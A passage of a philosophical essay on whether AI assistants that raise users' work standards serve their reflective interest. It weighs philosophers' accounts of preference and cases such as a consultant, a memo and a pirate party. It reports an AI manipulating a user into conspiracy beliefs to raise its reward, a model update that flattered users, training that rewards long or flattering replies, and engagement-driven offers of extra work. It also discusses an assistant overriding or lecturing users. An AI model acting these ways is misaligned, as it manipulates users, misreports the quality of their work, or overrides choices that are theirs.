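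The objection is harder to answer when the extra work is useful. A limit would stop Ana and Ben from making charts they both need, or deprive the client of checks that catch expensive mistakes. If Barlevy and Neal are right, lighter workloads would also make it harder for firms to find out who would be a good partner. And colleagues who agree to do less can act like a cartel, which protects its members at the expense of customers.

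Frank prefers a tax to a ban. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, he argues that positional competition, like pollution, harms people who can't easily avoid it, and he proposes taxing it as we would a polluting factory. People could still compete, but they would have more reason to stop when the benefit was small. In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein reply that Frank overstates the need for government, because people already have ways to reduce the waste. They also doubt his assumption that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax. If people compete over holidays as well as houses, moving them from work to leisure may only change what they compete over.

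A firm could use a price in a similar way without a new law. Ana and Ben's manager might list the extra analysis as a separate item and charge for the hours it takes, including review time. Clients who need it would pay. If most clients declined, the firm could drop it from the standard report, and neither consultant would look lazy for leaving it out.

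## When is a change in someone's standards in their own reflective interest?

Limits and fees can ease the pressure from colleagues and clients, but they don't help a consultant who now wants to write the second report herself. To decide whether her new standard is good for her, we need some idea of what makes something good for a person. Many philosophers start from what the person wants and add a condition, for example that she approves of wanting it, or that she would still want it if she knew more. These conditions are harder to apply if months of using an AI assistant have also changed how she judges.

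### Approving of what one wants

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can have desires about their own desires. According to his definitions, quoted on a Pomona College page, a *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as write a report, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not have, some other desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.

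Frankfurt described two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. The other, whom he called a wanton, has the same craving and doesn't care whether he acts on it. A consultant who works on Sundays and wishes she didn't want to is like the unwilling addict. If she is glad to be someone who wants to work on Sundays, she endorses her own will. The employees in the Berkeley study who sent prompts over lunch may have had no view about doing so at the time.

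A second-order desire doesn't obviously settle the matter. The consultant might approve of her ambition only because her firm admires busy people. She could ask whether she approves of that approval, but the same question arises at every further level. Frankfurt later answered that a person can stop asking once she is wholehearted, meaning she has no remaining conflict about the desire. But people can become wholehearted because habit has worn down their doubts, so we still need to know how she came to feel that way.

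### What a better-informed self would want

Richard Brandt suggested a different condition in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. If the consultant wants to write a second report because she believes it takes three hours, and the desire fades once she has taken in that it takes nine, the desire was not rational in Brandt's sense.

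Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him worse and clear liquids would help. A version of Lonnie who knew all this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, quotes his general test. A+ is a person, A, given full information and unlimited powers of imagination. What is good for A depends on what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want".

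Railton doesn't simply ask what A+ wants, because A+ already knows everything and so has no wish to look anything up, even though looking things up may be very good for A. Similarly, a perfectly informed consultant would not need an extra round of checks on her report, but she might want her real, fallible self to make them.

This test is most useful for correcting mistakes of fact. *The efficiency-gain illusion* found that people overestimated how much time AI would save. A consultant who set her standard after making the same mistake would probably change it if she knew how much time AI actually saved.

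The test works less well when the person doesn't know what a way of life feels like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel questioned whether one person could fully appreciate every life open to them, since knowing one life can change how another feels. The consultant, for example, might have to forget that she has managed two reports in a week to know how a one-report week feels to someone who never has.

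### Wants that adapt to what is possible

A person's wants can also depend on what she thinks she can have. *Sour Grapes* (Elster 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. This is a problem for the view that welfare is only a matter of satisfying wants, which implies that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, they are an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, so deliberately giving up a hopeless ambition doesn't count.

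Martha Nussbaum is concerned with people whose wishes adapt to deprivation or injustice. A woman who has never been able to own property, for example, may say she doesn't want to. Nussbaum therefore judges how people are doing both by how satisfied they feel and by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or take part in politics.

Serene Khader (2011) was wary of letting outsiders dismiss what poor women say they want. Under her definition, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and there is reason to think the person would change it after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. If a consultant has enough food, sleep and friends and chooses to write long reports, her preference would not meet this definition, even if it looks odd to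 others.

Bruckner (2009) argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it has adapted to what is possible, but she is not necessarily fooling herself.

When AI assistants change people's standards, the standards usually rise. The consultant raises hers because she can suddenly do more, whereas Elster's fox lowers his aspirations because he can't reach the grapes. The usual complaint about adaptive preferences, that a deprived person has learned not to mind, doesn't apply to her new standard, though it may apply to her old one. Perhaps she used to think charts were a waste of time because she couldn't draw them, and now that she has the assistant, she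 can admit that she always wanted them.

Still, she may want something mainly because it is within reach. A fox who never cared for grapes might eat two bunches a day once someone lowers the vine. We can't tell from the direction of a change whether it is good for the person.

### When the assistant changes the judge

After a year of writing two reports a week, the consultant may sincerely approve of doing so, though she would have disapproved just as sincerely before she had the assistant. If the assistant helped to change her values, her approval is partly a product of what we are asking her to judge. Her earlier disapproval isn't neutral either, because she had not yet tried the alternative.

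The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied the most dramatic cases of this kind, which she calls transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their core preferences or goals. Her main example is having a first child. Another, which Paul (2019) revisits in a symposium on her book, is an invitation to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted recommend it, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and you can't know what being a vampire is like until it is too late.

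Getting an AI assistant is a much smaller step, and the consultant can probably imagine a two-report week because she has had busy weeks before. But Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up slowly over a long time. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about love. A first coffee or dinner together doesn't change anyone much, but after decades a couple may have become people they could not have imagined. If the consultant's standard rises a little each month, she may never decide at any one moment whether to become someone who needs to write two reports a week.

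In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes wondering for a long time whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while his values as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes treating himself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. A good choice does well by a weighted average of their values.

Suppose the consultant's two selves would rate her possible lives out of ten as follows.

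| | One report a week | Two reports a week |
|---|---|---|
| Her self before the change | 8 | 4 |
| Her self a year later, if she takes on two | 3 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight of the later self. If she stays at one report, her values don't change and both selves rate her life at 8. If she moves to two, the average is

4 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 4 + 5*w*

which is above 8 only if *w* is more than 0.8. With equal weights it is 6.5, so she should stay at one report.

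Suppose she moved to two reports and, a year later, is thinking of going back to one. If her new values would last, going back scores 8 from her earlier self and 3 from her later self, an average of 5.5, while continuing with two averages 6.5. With the same weights, the method therefore favors staying with one report before the change but continuing with two after it. A user who says she wouldn't go back may be right, although she might also have been right not to begin.

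According to the encyclopedia, Paul made two objections to Pettigrew's method in 2022. The first is that it treats a person's future selves like other people, when each of us has to live as one person. The second is that it requires us to compare the ratings of different selves. If the later consultant's 9 were worth 18 on her earlier scale, the equally weighted average for two reports would be 11, and she should take on the second report after all. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether it succeeds is an open question.

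People's values also change without any new technology. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* gives the example of someone who is delighted at 20 to have a job with constant travel but would rather stay home at 40. Nobody would say that this person had been wronged by growing older. The consultant's new values are more suspect only if something was wrong with how she acquired them.

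### Which self should an AI system serve?

Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they train a system to satisfy its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant can respect her original wish or her present one, but not both. Alternatively, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she would end up content in a state that would have horrified her at the start.

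Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise by letting the person's ratings change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In simplified notation, let *r*(*j*, *t*) be the rating that a user's self in week *j* gives to what happens in week *t*. Over *n* weeks, a developer could train an assistant to maximise any of these totals:

- *r*(1, 1) + *r*(2, 2) + … + *r*(*n*, *n*), where each self rates its own week
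- *r*(1, 1) + *r*(1, 2) + … + *r*(1, *n*), where the first self rates every week
- *r*(*n*, 1) + *r*(*n*, 2) + … + *r*(*n*, *n*), where the last self rates every week

If users rate each week by the standards they hold that week, an assistant can score higher by making them easier to please. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them. The first scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. Over ten steps the total is 800, so the AI does best by converting him.

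Using only the first self's ratings prevents some of this but creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served only his first self would push him into poetry and keep him there.

They compare eight possible aims for an AI system and find a flaw in each.

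| Whose ratings the AI tries to satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Each self's, for its own moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The last self's | Permits any influence that the last self approves of |
| The first self's | Can lock in old values or leave later selves miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person develop better values |
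| Each self's, but without altering how the person would have changed | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| The present self's, looking one step ahead | Still permits some manipulation, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| A single "correct" set | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every possible self's, compared with the AI doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

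The last aim in the table, which is the researchers' own proposal, is useful in practice. In the consultant's case, it rules out nudging her towards two reports, because her earlier self rates that life at 4 rather than 8. But both selves would presumably like to write the same report in five hours instead of ten, so the assistant could still help with that.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each aim can go wrong without showing how often it does. Carroll and colleagues add that changing the story behind an example, while keeping its numbers, can make the same influence look desirable. Suppose Bob hated exercise until his assistant got him to try it, and then loved it. The ratings could be identical to those in the conspiracy case, so the difference must lie in something other than the ratings. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between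 helping only in ways that are clearly safe and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why informed preferences are only part of the answer. If someone changes because she has learned a fact, an assistant can aim at what she would want once she knew it. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort or taking up a new way of life, and their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. The paper suggests that a general-purpose assistant should follow society's idea of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. On this view, a good assistant lets a person's values grow without manipulating or restricting them.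 This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are manipulative.

Later papers disagree about what should replace preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, also rejects preference matching. But it objects that even coherent preferences a community considers legitimate can damage society, and that people who negotiate standards may write their bad values into them. The two consultants who each gave up a free afternoon to outdo the other are a mild example. Each might endorse the choice on reflection, but both would be better off if neither had made it.

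*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns against holding people to their old values. An assistant that learns only from a user's past choices gives no weight to the user's future selves. In the paper's experiments, tying a system more closely to past preferences lowered the population's overall utility, although this result depends on whose values define utility. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that neither earlier nor later preferences always deserve priority, and that the right choice depends on why they differ. A later preference deserves more weight if the person has thought harder since, but not if she no longer considers all the information.

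In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will influence what people want and propose several constraints on that influence. For example, the person should endorse the outcome at the end, and the AI should not add to factual errors that shape her preferences. Because an AI could manufacture that endorsement, they also limit how far it may move someone from where she would otherwise have been, though they leave the size of the limit open.

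A limit on the amount of change can't separate good changes from bad ones, though. The consultant's standard may rise gradually over months. A disabled person who finds he can suddenly do a job he had given up on might change much faster, and he probably wouldn't want a developer to slow him down. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem when they say that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

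### Do raised standards harm users?

The argument that an assistant harms people by raising their standards has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The user's standard rose because of the tool.
2. The user did not choose the rise.
3. The user would reject it on reflection.
4. So the tool fails the user.

There is not yet much evidence that tools raise standards, because the studies of AI at work didn't measure what people considered good enough. Even where a standard did rise, the tool may have been only one of the causes, just as the electric washer was only one of the reasons homes became cleaner.

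It is harder to say whether users choose the rise in their standards. The consultant chose to write each report, but not to become someone who feels lazy after writing only one. People do sometimes choose this kind of change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of practising an art in order to appreciate it more. But most of us didn't choose our taste in food or our sense of humour, and we don't usually think this harmed us. Choosing a higher standard doesn't make it good either, since someone can deliberately take up a punishing routine and regret it. So the lack of a choice is at most a reason to look at how the change happened.

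The argument rests mostly on the claim that users would reject the change on reflection, but their answer may depend on whether they reflect before or after their standards change. The consultant would have rejected the two-report week beforehand but would accept it afterward. Ye found that some employees felt stretched once they stepped back from their prompting, which suggests that some people would reject at least part of the change. But researchers haven't yet asked a large group of users, when they are calm and informed, whether they are glad that their standards rose.

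If all three premises are true of someone, the tool has failed her in one respect, but it may still be good for her overall. A housewife who resented washing sheets by machine every week might have resented scrubbing them by hand far more. The fault may also lie elsewhere, for example with an employer who raised her targets whenever the tool saved her time.

The argument therefore succeeds for some users and fails for others, so its premises have to be checked for each person. It is strongest when the person's earlier and present selves agree. If the consultant would have refused to answer routine email on Sundays before she had an assistant, and still thinks it pointless now that she answers it, we don't have to decide which of her selves has more authority.

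### Four tests and three cases

No single condition is enough to show that a new standard is in someone's reflective interest, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Informed endorsement | Does the person approve of the standard, knowing what it costs, what it achieves and what others really expect? |
| Acceptable process of change | Would they still approve if they knew how the standard came to rise? |
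| Endorsement over time | Do their earlier and later selves both accept it, in calm weeks as well as busy ones? |
| Freedom to go back | Could they return to the old standard without a heavy penalty? |

The first two tests draw on Brandt, Railton and Elster, and the test of time draws on Pettigrew and Paul. The importance of being able to go back is a theme of *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which distinguishes satisfying a preference induced by an AI system from helping people live by commitments they understand, endorse and can revise. It adds that people need to be able to refuse or leave.

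A change that fails one test can still be in someone's reflective interest. Becoming a parent can't be reversed, for example, but many parents are right not to regret it. Failing one test is a reason to look more closely at how the change does on the others.

Suppose an estate agent gets 60 messages a day. His AI assistant drafts every reply, and he approves each one within three minutes of the message arriving. At half a minute each, the approvals take only 30 minutes a day, but over 16 waking hours they interrupt him every 16 minutes on average. He says he likes being known for his speed.

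The agent's endorsement may not be well informed, because he may be overestimating how fast his clients want an answer, as the receivers in Giurge and Bohns' experiments did. If he learned that most clients would happily wait until the evening, and was relieved to slow down, that would suggest his standard had rested on a mistake. He might reasonably keep it if he learned that buyers usually go with whoever answers first.

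The process may also fail the test, because he never decided to be available all day. He answered one message quickly because the draft was ready, and his clients got used to quick replies. His present approval is also weak evidence, since the professionals with BlackBerrys came to see their shrinking autonomy as indispensable. His opinion would be better evidence after a two-week holiday during which a colleague took his messages.

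Going back to slower replies would be the hardest part, because clients used to hearing from him within three minutes may take an hour's silence as neglect. The new standard is probably not in his reflective interest unless his speed wins him business he values more than an uninterrupted dinner.

A man with a muscle disease has wanted to write a history of his town for twenty years, but the book was out of reach because typing exhausts him within ten minutes. With an AI assistant that takes dictation, finds documents and keeps his notes in order, he now works on it three hours a day. He used to be satisfied with a paragraph a week and now expects a page a day.

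Measured in hours, this is an enormous rebound, and a study that counted only his free time would record a loss. But he has wanted to do this work all along, so the change is largely a response to the work becoming easier, and his earlier self would be delighted. He knows what the work involves, and the assistant changed his expectations by removing an obstacle, not by pressuring him. He clearly passes the tests of endorsement and process.

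Still, he may have lived well in his old life on a paragraph a week, and an outsider should be careful not to assume that he had only been making the best of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare shows how hard it is to compare lives in this way. His own account of those years should count for more than an outsider's guess.

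He can go back to writing less whenever he likes, because nobody is waiting for the book. But he can't keep up his new standard without the assistant, so he would lose a great deal if the company raised the price or withdrew the product. That is a good reason to want a reliable service and copies of his notes in a format other programs can open, but it isn't a reason to think he should have expected less of himself.

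A father used to give his daughter a birthday party with a cake, six friends and some games in the garden, which took him two hours to prepare. This year his AI assistant suggested a pirate theme, then a treasure map, a set of rhyming clues and personalised invitations. Each addition took only a few minutes to approve, but printing, cutting out, shopping and hiding the clues took the rest of the weekend. He spent eleven hours on the party in all, and he now thinks a cake and some games would be a poor effort.

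What he should think depends largely on facts he could find out. His daughter may have loved the treasure hunt, or she may have liked the cake best and barely looked at the map. If he enjoyed making the clues, some of those eleven hours were a hobby. But if he kept telling her during those hours that he was too busy to play, the preparation worked against his reason for giving the party. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar conflict in which a person works to support a family until the work interferes with family life. They suggest revising the lesser goal to fit the deeper one.

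The assistant didn't deceive him, but it proposed the extras one at a time and never showed him the total. He might have turned down an eleven-hour party, even though he agreed to each part of it. He would have made a better-informed choice if he had seen the full estimate first.

His standard also affects other people. His daughter may expect another pirate party next year, and the parents of her six friends may feel they have to match it. Some of those parents might prefer the old kind of party and be waiting for someone else to hold one. He could find out how free he is to go back to the old kind by asking his daughter what she would like next year before he asks the assistant.

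## What should an assistant do when doing more may not serve the user?

Before the pirate party, the father needed to know how long the optional extras would take. Whether an assistant tells its user this depends on how its developer trained it and designed the product. Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and parts of each are relevant to when an assistant should do less.

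### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, to have. When someone gives Claude a task, it should consider what they want right now, their deeper goal, their unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the content rewritten. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should mention the second but need not fix it.

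Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid encouraging people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

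They are equally concerned with the opposite mistake. Claude should not lecture people, add needless warnings, doubt their ability to make informed decisions, or check in more often than a simple task requires. An assistant that told a user to go to bed whenever she opened a document after 10 p.m. would be doing several of these things.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision (OpenAI, 2025). If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should point this out briefly and let the user decide. In one example, a user who is saving for a home wants to quit their job tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. The assistant should mention the savings goal before it drafts anything.

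OpenAI's assistant assumes by default that people's long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". All three are more often reasons to do more than to do less. OpenAI doesn't exclude other goals, such as rest or time with family, but an assistant that considered only the three it names would more readily suggest writing another draft than going to bed early.

Some of OpenAI's other instructions also favour more work. The assistant should "take on laborious tasks without complaint or hesitation" and generally comply with long requests without questioning them. In a chat, OpenAI encourages it to ask follow-up questions and tells it not to end the conversation until the user signs off. If the user thanks it and says that makes sense, OpenAI recommends asking whether they need anything else.

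Other instructions limit what the assistant does. It should ask questions to help the user, not merely to keep them talking. When it translates or reformats a text, it should change nothing else. It also needs approval before taking any action the request doesn't clearly imply.

OpenAI has since revised these instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on October 29, 2026, with clearer guidance on subjects including human intent, memory and personalization.

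An earlier report from Google DeepMind, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), explains why such instructions are hard to write. An assistant may see only what people choose, not what they would ideally want. It may then satisfy their short-term wishes even when this harms their wellbeing, especially if its developer earns more by doing so. The report called the balance between short-term wishes and wellbeing "one of the most important open questions" in the design of assistants.

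Anthropic and OpenAI have since given somewhat different answers. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, so Claude must work out what a person would endorse. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules about whose instructions take priority. The two approaches may often lead to the same reply, since both companies want the assistant to voice a concern and then leave the choice to the user.

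### Why training can pull the other way

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why a model may not behave as its developer intends. Training may lag behind the latest instructions or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

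Training on ratings can teach a model to do more than the user needs. Developers often show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more replies like the winner. The rater doesn't see the hour a user might spend checking the reply. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for longer answers reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training. Developers have had years since then to correct for length, but the result shows how easily raters can mistake a longer reply for a better one.

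OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o to flatter people. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

How much people use a product can also mislead developers. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. If the next item on a website is tempting enough, the impulsive side continues. Otherwise, the deliberate side decides whether continuing is worth the time. The company sees only how long the person stays.

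Here is a simplified version for an assistant that helps to write memos. After each draft, there is a chance *p* that impulse leads the user to ask for another polish. If it doesn't, her deliberate side stops. The average number of polishes is then

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose the first draft leaves her better off by the equivalent of 30 minutes of free time. Each polish takes her ten minutes to request and read, but improves the memo by an amount she values at only two minutes, so she loses eight. On average, the assistant is worth

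30 − 8*p*/(1 − *p*)

minutes to her.

| Chance of another polish, *p* | Average polishes | Time spent on polishes | Value of the assistant to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 40 minutes | −2 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 minutes | −42 minutes |

A developer could raise *p* by ending every reply with an offer the user can accept in one click. People would then spend up to nine times as long polishing, which would look like a great success in the usage figures. But once *p* is above about 0.79, the user would be better off never opening the assistant for a memo. This helps explain why people sometimes delete an app they benefited from.

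More use can also be a good sign. If each polish were worth fifteen minutes to the user, she would gain five minutes every time, and using the assistant more would benefit her more. Usage figures would be identical in both cases, so the developer has to find another way to learn whether people value what they are doing.

Kleinberg and colleagues had media feeds in mind, where the next item appears without the user asking. Asking an assistant for another round of polishing takes more effort, unless the assistant has already suggested it.

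Assistants do offer extra work, though there seems to be no good published count of how often they do so, how many people accept, or how many are later glad they did. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted one of its models to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…", which suggests that they had become common enough to annoy people. In January it had shortened a model's default thinking time because it observed that users preferred faster replies. Users may well be right to prefer them, but a preference that people showed in the moment became the default for everyone.

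The best evidence of later regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as one in which Claude wrote an entire message to the user's partner and the user sent it unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

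Users rated the potentially harmful conversations higher than others. But ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, and some users said they should have trusted their own intuition. The study concerns personal advice more than extra work, and only some users rate their conversations. Still, it suggests that people can like a reply when they read it but later regret using it.

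### A fourth polish at eleven at night

Suppose a project manager has written a one-page memo telling eight colleagues how to book travel from next month. Her assistant has polished it three times, and at 11 pm she asks for a fourth. The memo is clear and correct, and any further changes would be a matter of taste. The assistant has access to the time and the memo's audience, but not to her reason for still working.

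| Response | What it respects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the memo | Her request and her right to decide | She spends more time on changes that hardly matter |
| Polish it and say that it was already fit for its purpose | Her request, and her interest in knowing that she can stop | The assistant may have misjudged the purpose, or may sound as if it is flattering or criticising her |
| Ask when she needs it | The possibility that the memo can wait | She has to answer a question to get a one-minute job done |
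| Decline | Her sleep, if that is what she needs | The assistant overrides her on a matter that is hers to decide |

If the assistant just polishes the memo, it treats her as an adult who knows what she wants. She may enjoy choosing the right word, or find it calming at the end of a bad day. But each new version also makes the last one seem to need work, and she has to reread the memo to check that the meaning hasn't changed. An assistant can always find something to change, so it will keep returning altered versions unless it is willing to tell her that the memo needs no changes.

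An assistant can give the user the polished memo and add a comment. It might say that it changed two phrases, that the previous version was already clear enough for her colleagues, and that she could send either. The comment takes about five seconds to read. If it leads only one user in a hundred to stop half an hour sooner, it saves an average of 18 seconds per user. People would soon get tired of hearing it, so the assistant should say it once per document rather than with every version.

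The comment should be about the memo rather than about her. OpenAI tells its models not to make unsolicited personal remarks. In its example, a student wants help with algebra while a television is on in the background, and the assistant should not suggest turning it off. Pointing out that it's late would be a similar intrusion, but telling her the memo is ready is ordinary feedback on her work. That feedback also has to be true. A model trained on ratings could learn to call everything ready because people like to hear it.

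Asking about the deadline makes sense if the answer would change what the assistant does. If she needs the memo at eight tomorrow, the assistant should polish it now. If she needs it on Friday, she could look at it in the morning, when she is more likely to notice real problems. But answering the question would take her almost as long as the assistant would take to polish the memo. Asking would be more useful before a big job, such as a night of research that she would have to read the next day.

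Declining is the worst response here. The memo is harmless, and she may edit it by hand, which would keep her up longer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to say when it disagrees with how a user wants something done, and then do it the user's way. The case for declining would be stronger if she had told the assistant last week not to let her edit anything after ten.

Here, the assistant should polish the memo and say that it was already good enough for its purpose. If she then asks for a fifth version, it should write one without repeating the comment. If she had mentioned that the memo was also going to the board, or that her boss had sent back the third version, the comment would probably be wrong, and the assistant should polish the memo without making it.

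### Making it easier to stop

The memo case is difficult largely because it arises so late. By the fourth polish, the assistant can only comment. Developers have more options if they design the product so that the user decides earlier how much work she wants.

An assistant can fit its effort to the purpose of a task by finding out at the start who will read the document and what they need to do afterwards. Without knowing the purpose, it can't tell when to stop polishing. A travel memo for eight people is finished once they know how to book a trip. A contract needs more care, because a vague sentence could cost a lot of money. The assistant may still do too little when the user wanted its best work, so it should tell her what it left out. Askell and colleagues likewise want Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't doing as well as it can.

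Separating the request from optional extras would help the consultant whose assistant added an appendix on her client's competitors. The assistant could write only the report, then offer the appendix with a note that she would need about 25 minutes to check it. An appendix that doesn't exist yet is easier to turn down, and if she wants it, she only has to wait a few minutes. The assistant should also give the total time for all the extras, which was nine hours for the pirate party.

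Keeping to limits the user has set is harder, because she may want to break them. For agents that work on their own, OpenAI proposes a written record of what the user has agreed to, including which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. A similar record could protect the user's time, for example by allowing two rounds of revision and no messages to clients after six. But under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction from the user normally replaces an earlier one, so she could lift the limit whenever she was tempted to break it, as in the example of Alice and the fast food.

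One solution is to let the user decide, when she sets a limit, how firm it should be. She might choose a reminder, a ten-minute wait, or a rule that she can change only the next morning, with an exception for emergencies. The assistant would then hold her to her own decision instead of making one for her. She could still set the limit badly, so she should be able to review it at a calm moment.

Giurge and Bohns suggest that senders schedule replies for working hours, and assistants could also do this for them. If the project manager answers a colleague at 11 pm, her assistant could hold the message until morning unless she marks it urgent. The colleague gets an undisturbed evening and doesn't learn to expect answers at night. This can go wrong if the colleague is in another time zone or needed the answer that evening. If every assistant released its messages at nine o'clock, people would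 start the day with a full inbox, so it would be better to spread them over the morning.

Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated the time they saved, and showing people how long they spend on review could correct this. If a project manager saw that her assistant had drafted the memo in one minute and that she had then spent 41 minutes reviewing it, she might stop sooner next time. The figure would be approximate, because software can measure how long a document is open but not whether anyone is reading it. It should also be private, because an employer who could see the 41 minutes might set a target of 30.

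Each of these features takes a little of the user's attention, and too many of them would defeat the purpose. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. A developer could avoid this by having the assistant ask about purpose, extras and limits together at the start of a large task, and skip these questions for small ones.

### Who decides what is enough?

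The most obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, because it interferes with someone's choices for their own good. The project manager asked for a polish, not an opinion on whether she needed one. The objection is convincing if the assistant declines, and more so if it secretly puts less effort into the fourth version. It is much weaker if the assistant only adds a single true sentence that she is free to ignore.

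An assistant that never mentions stopping still influences how much work the user does when it suggests an appendix, a Wednesday update and another round of edits. Saying that a memo is finished seems no more paternalistic than saying that it could be better.

A popular assistant gives its opinion to millions of people, so if it calls every plain memo good enough, it could lower standards that people have good reasons to hold. Someone writing the history of his town, for example, doesn't need to hear that his chapter is adequate for a local readership. Users should be able to turn such comments off, and the assistant should judge each user's work by what that user is trying to achieve.

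Another objection is that an assistant knows too little about the user's life to say what would serve her. The project manager may be working late because she spent the afternoon with her sick father, or because one of her eight colleagues will decide on her promotion. An assistant that guessed whether she needed sleep would often be wrong.

An assistant can see the text but may know little about the user's situation, so it has good reason to comment on the text and make its assumptions clear. It might tell a user that her memo is ready if it is only going to her team. The less the assistant knows, the gentler it should be. Suppose it is right 70 percent of the time when it thinks a user would rather stop. The other 30 percent would lose a few seconds if it only commented, but they would lose help they needed if it declined. Access to the user's calendar and past conversations would improve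 its guesses, but she might find a well-informed opinion about her private life more intrusive than a clumsy one.

The employer may also object, since it often pays for the assistant and wants more output. Both companies give businesses considerable control over the assistant. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so a firm that built its own assistant could tell it always to suggest improvements. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a business's reasonable decisions about its product without asking for reasons. A firm is also entitled to decide how good its memos should be.

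During working hours, the employer's interests and the user's are closer than they look. If her time costs the firm $60 an hour, 40 minutes of needless polishing costs it $40, for a memo her colleagues will read once. At 11 pm their interests diverge, because the firm pays nothing extra for a salaried employee's evening. An assistant can't resolve that conflict, but it can at least avoid telling her that the memo needs more work when it doesn't, and leave decisions about evening work to her, her employer and the law.

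### How to measure success

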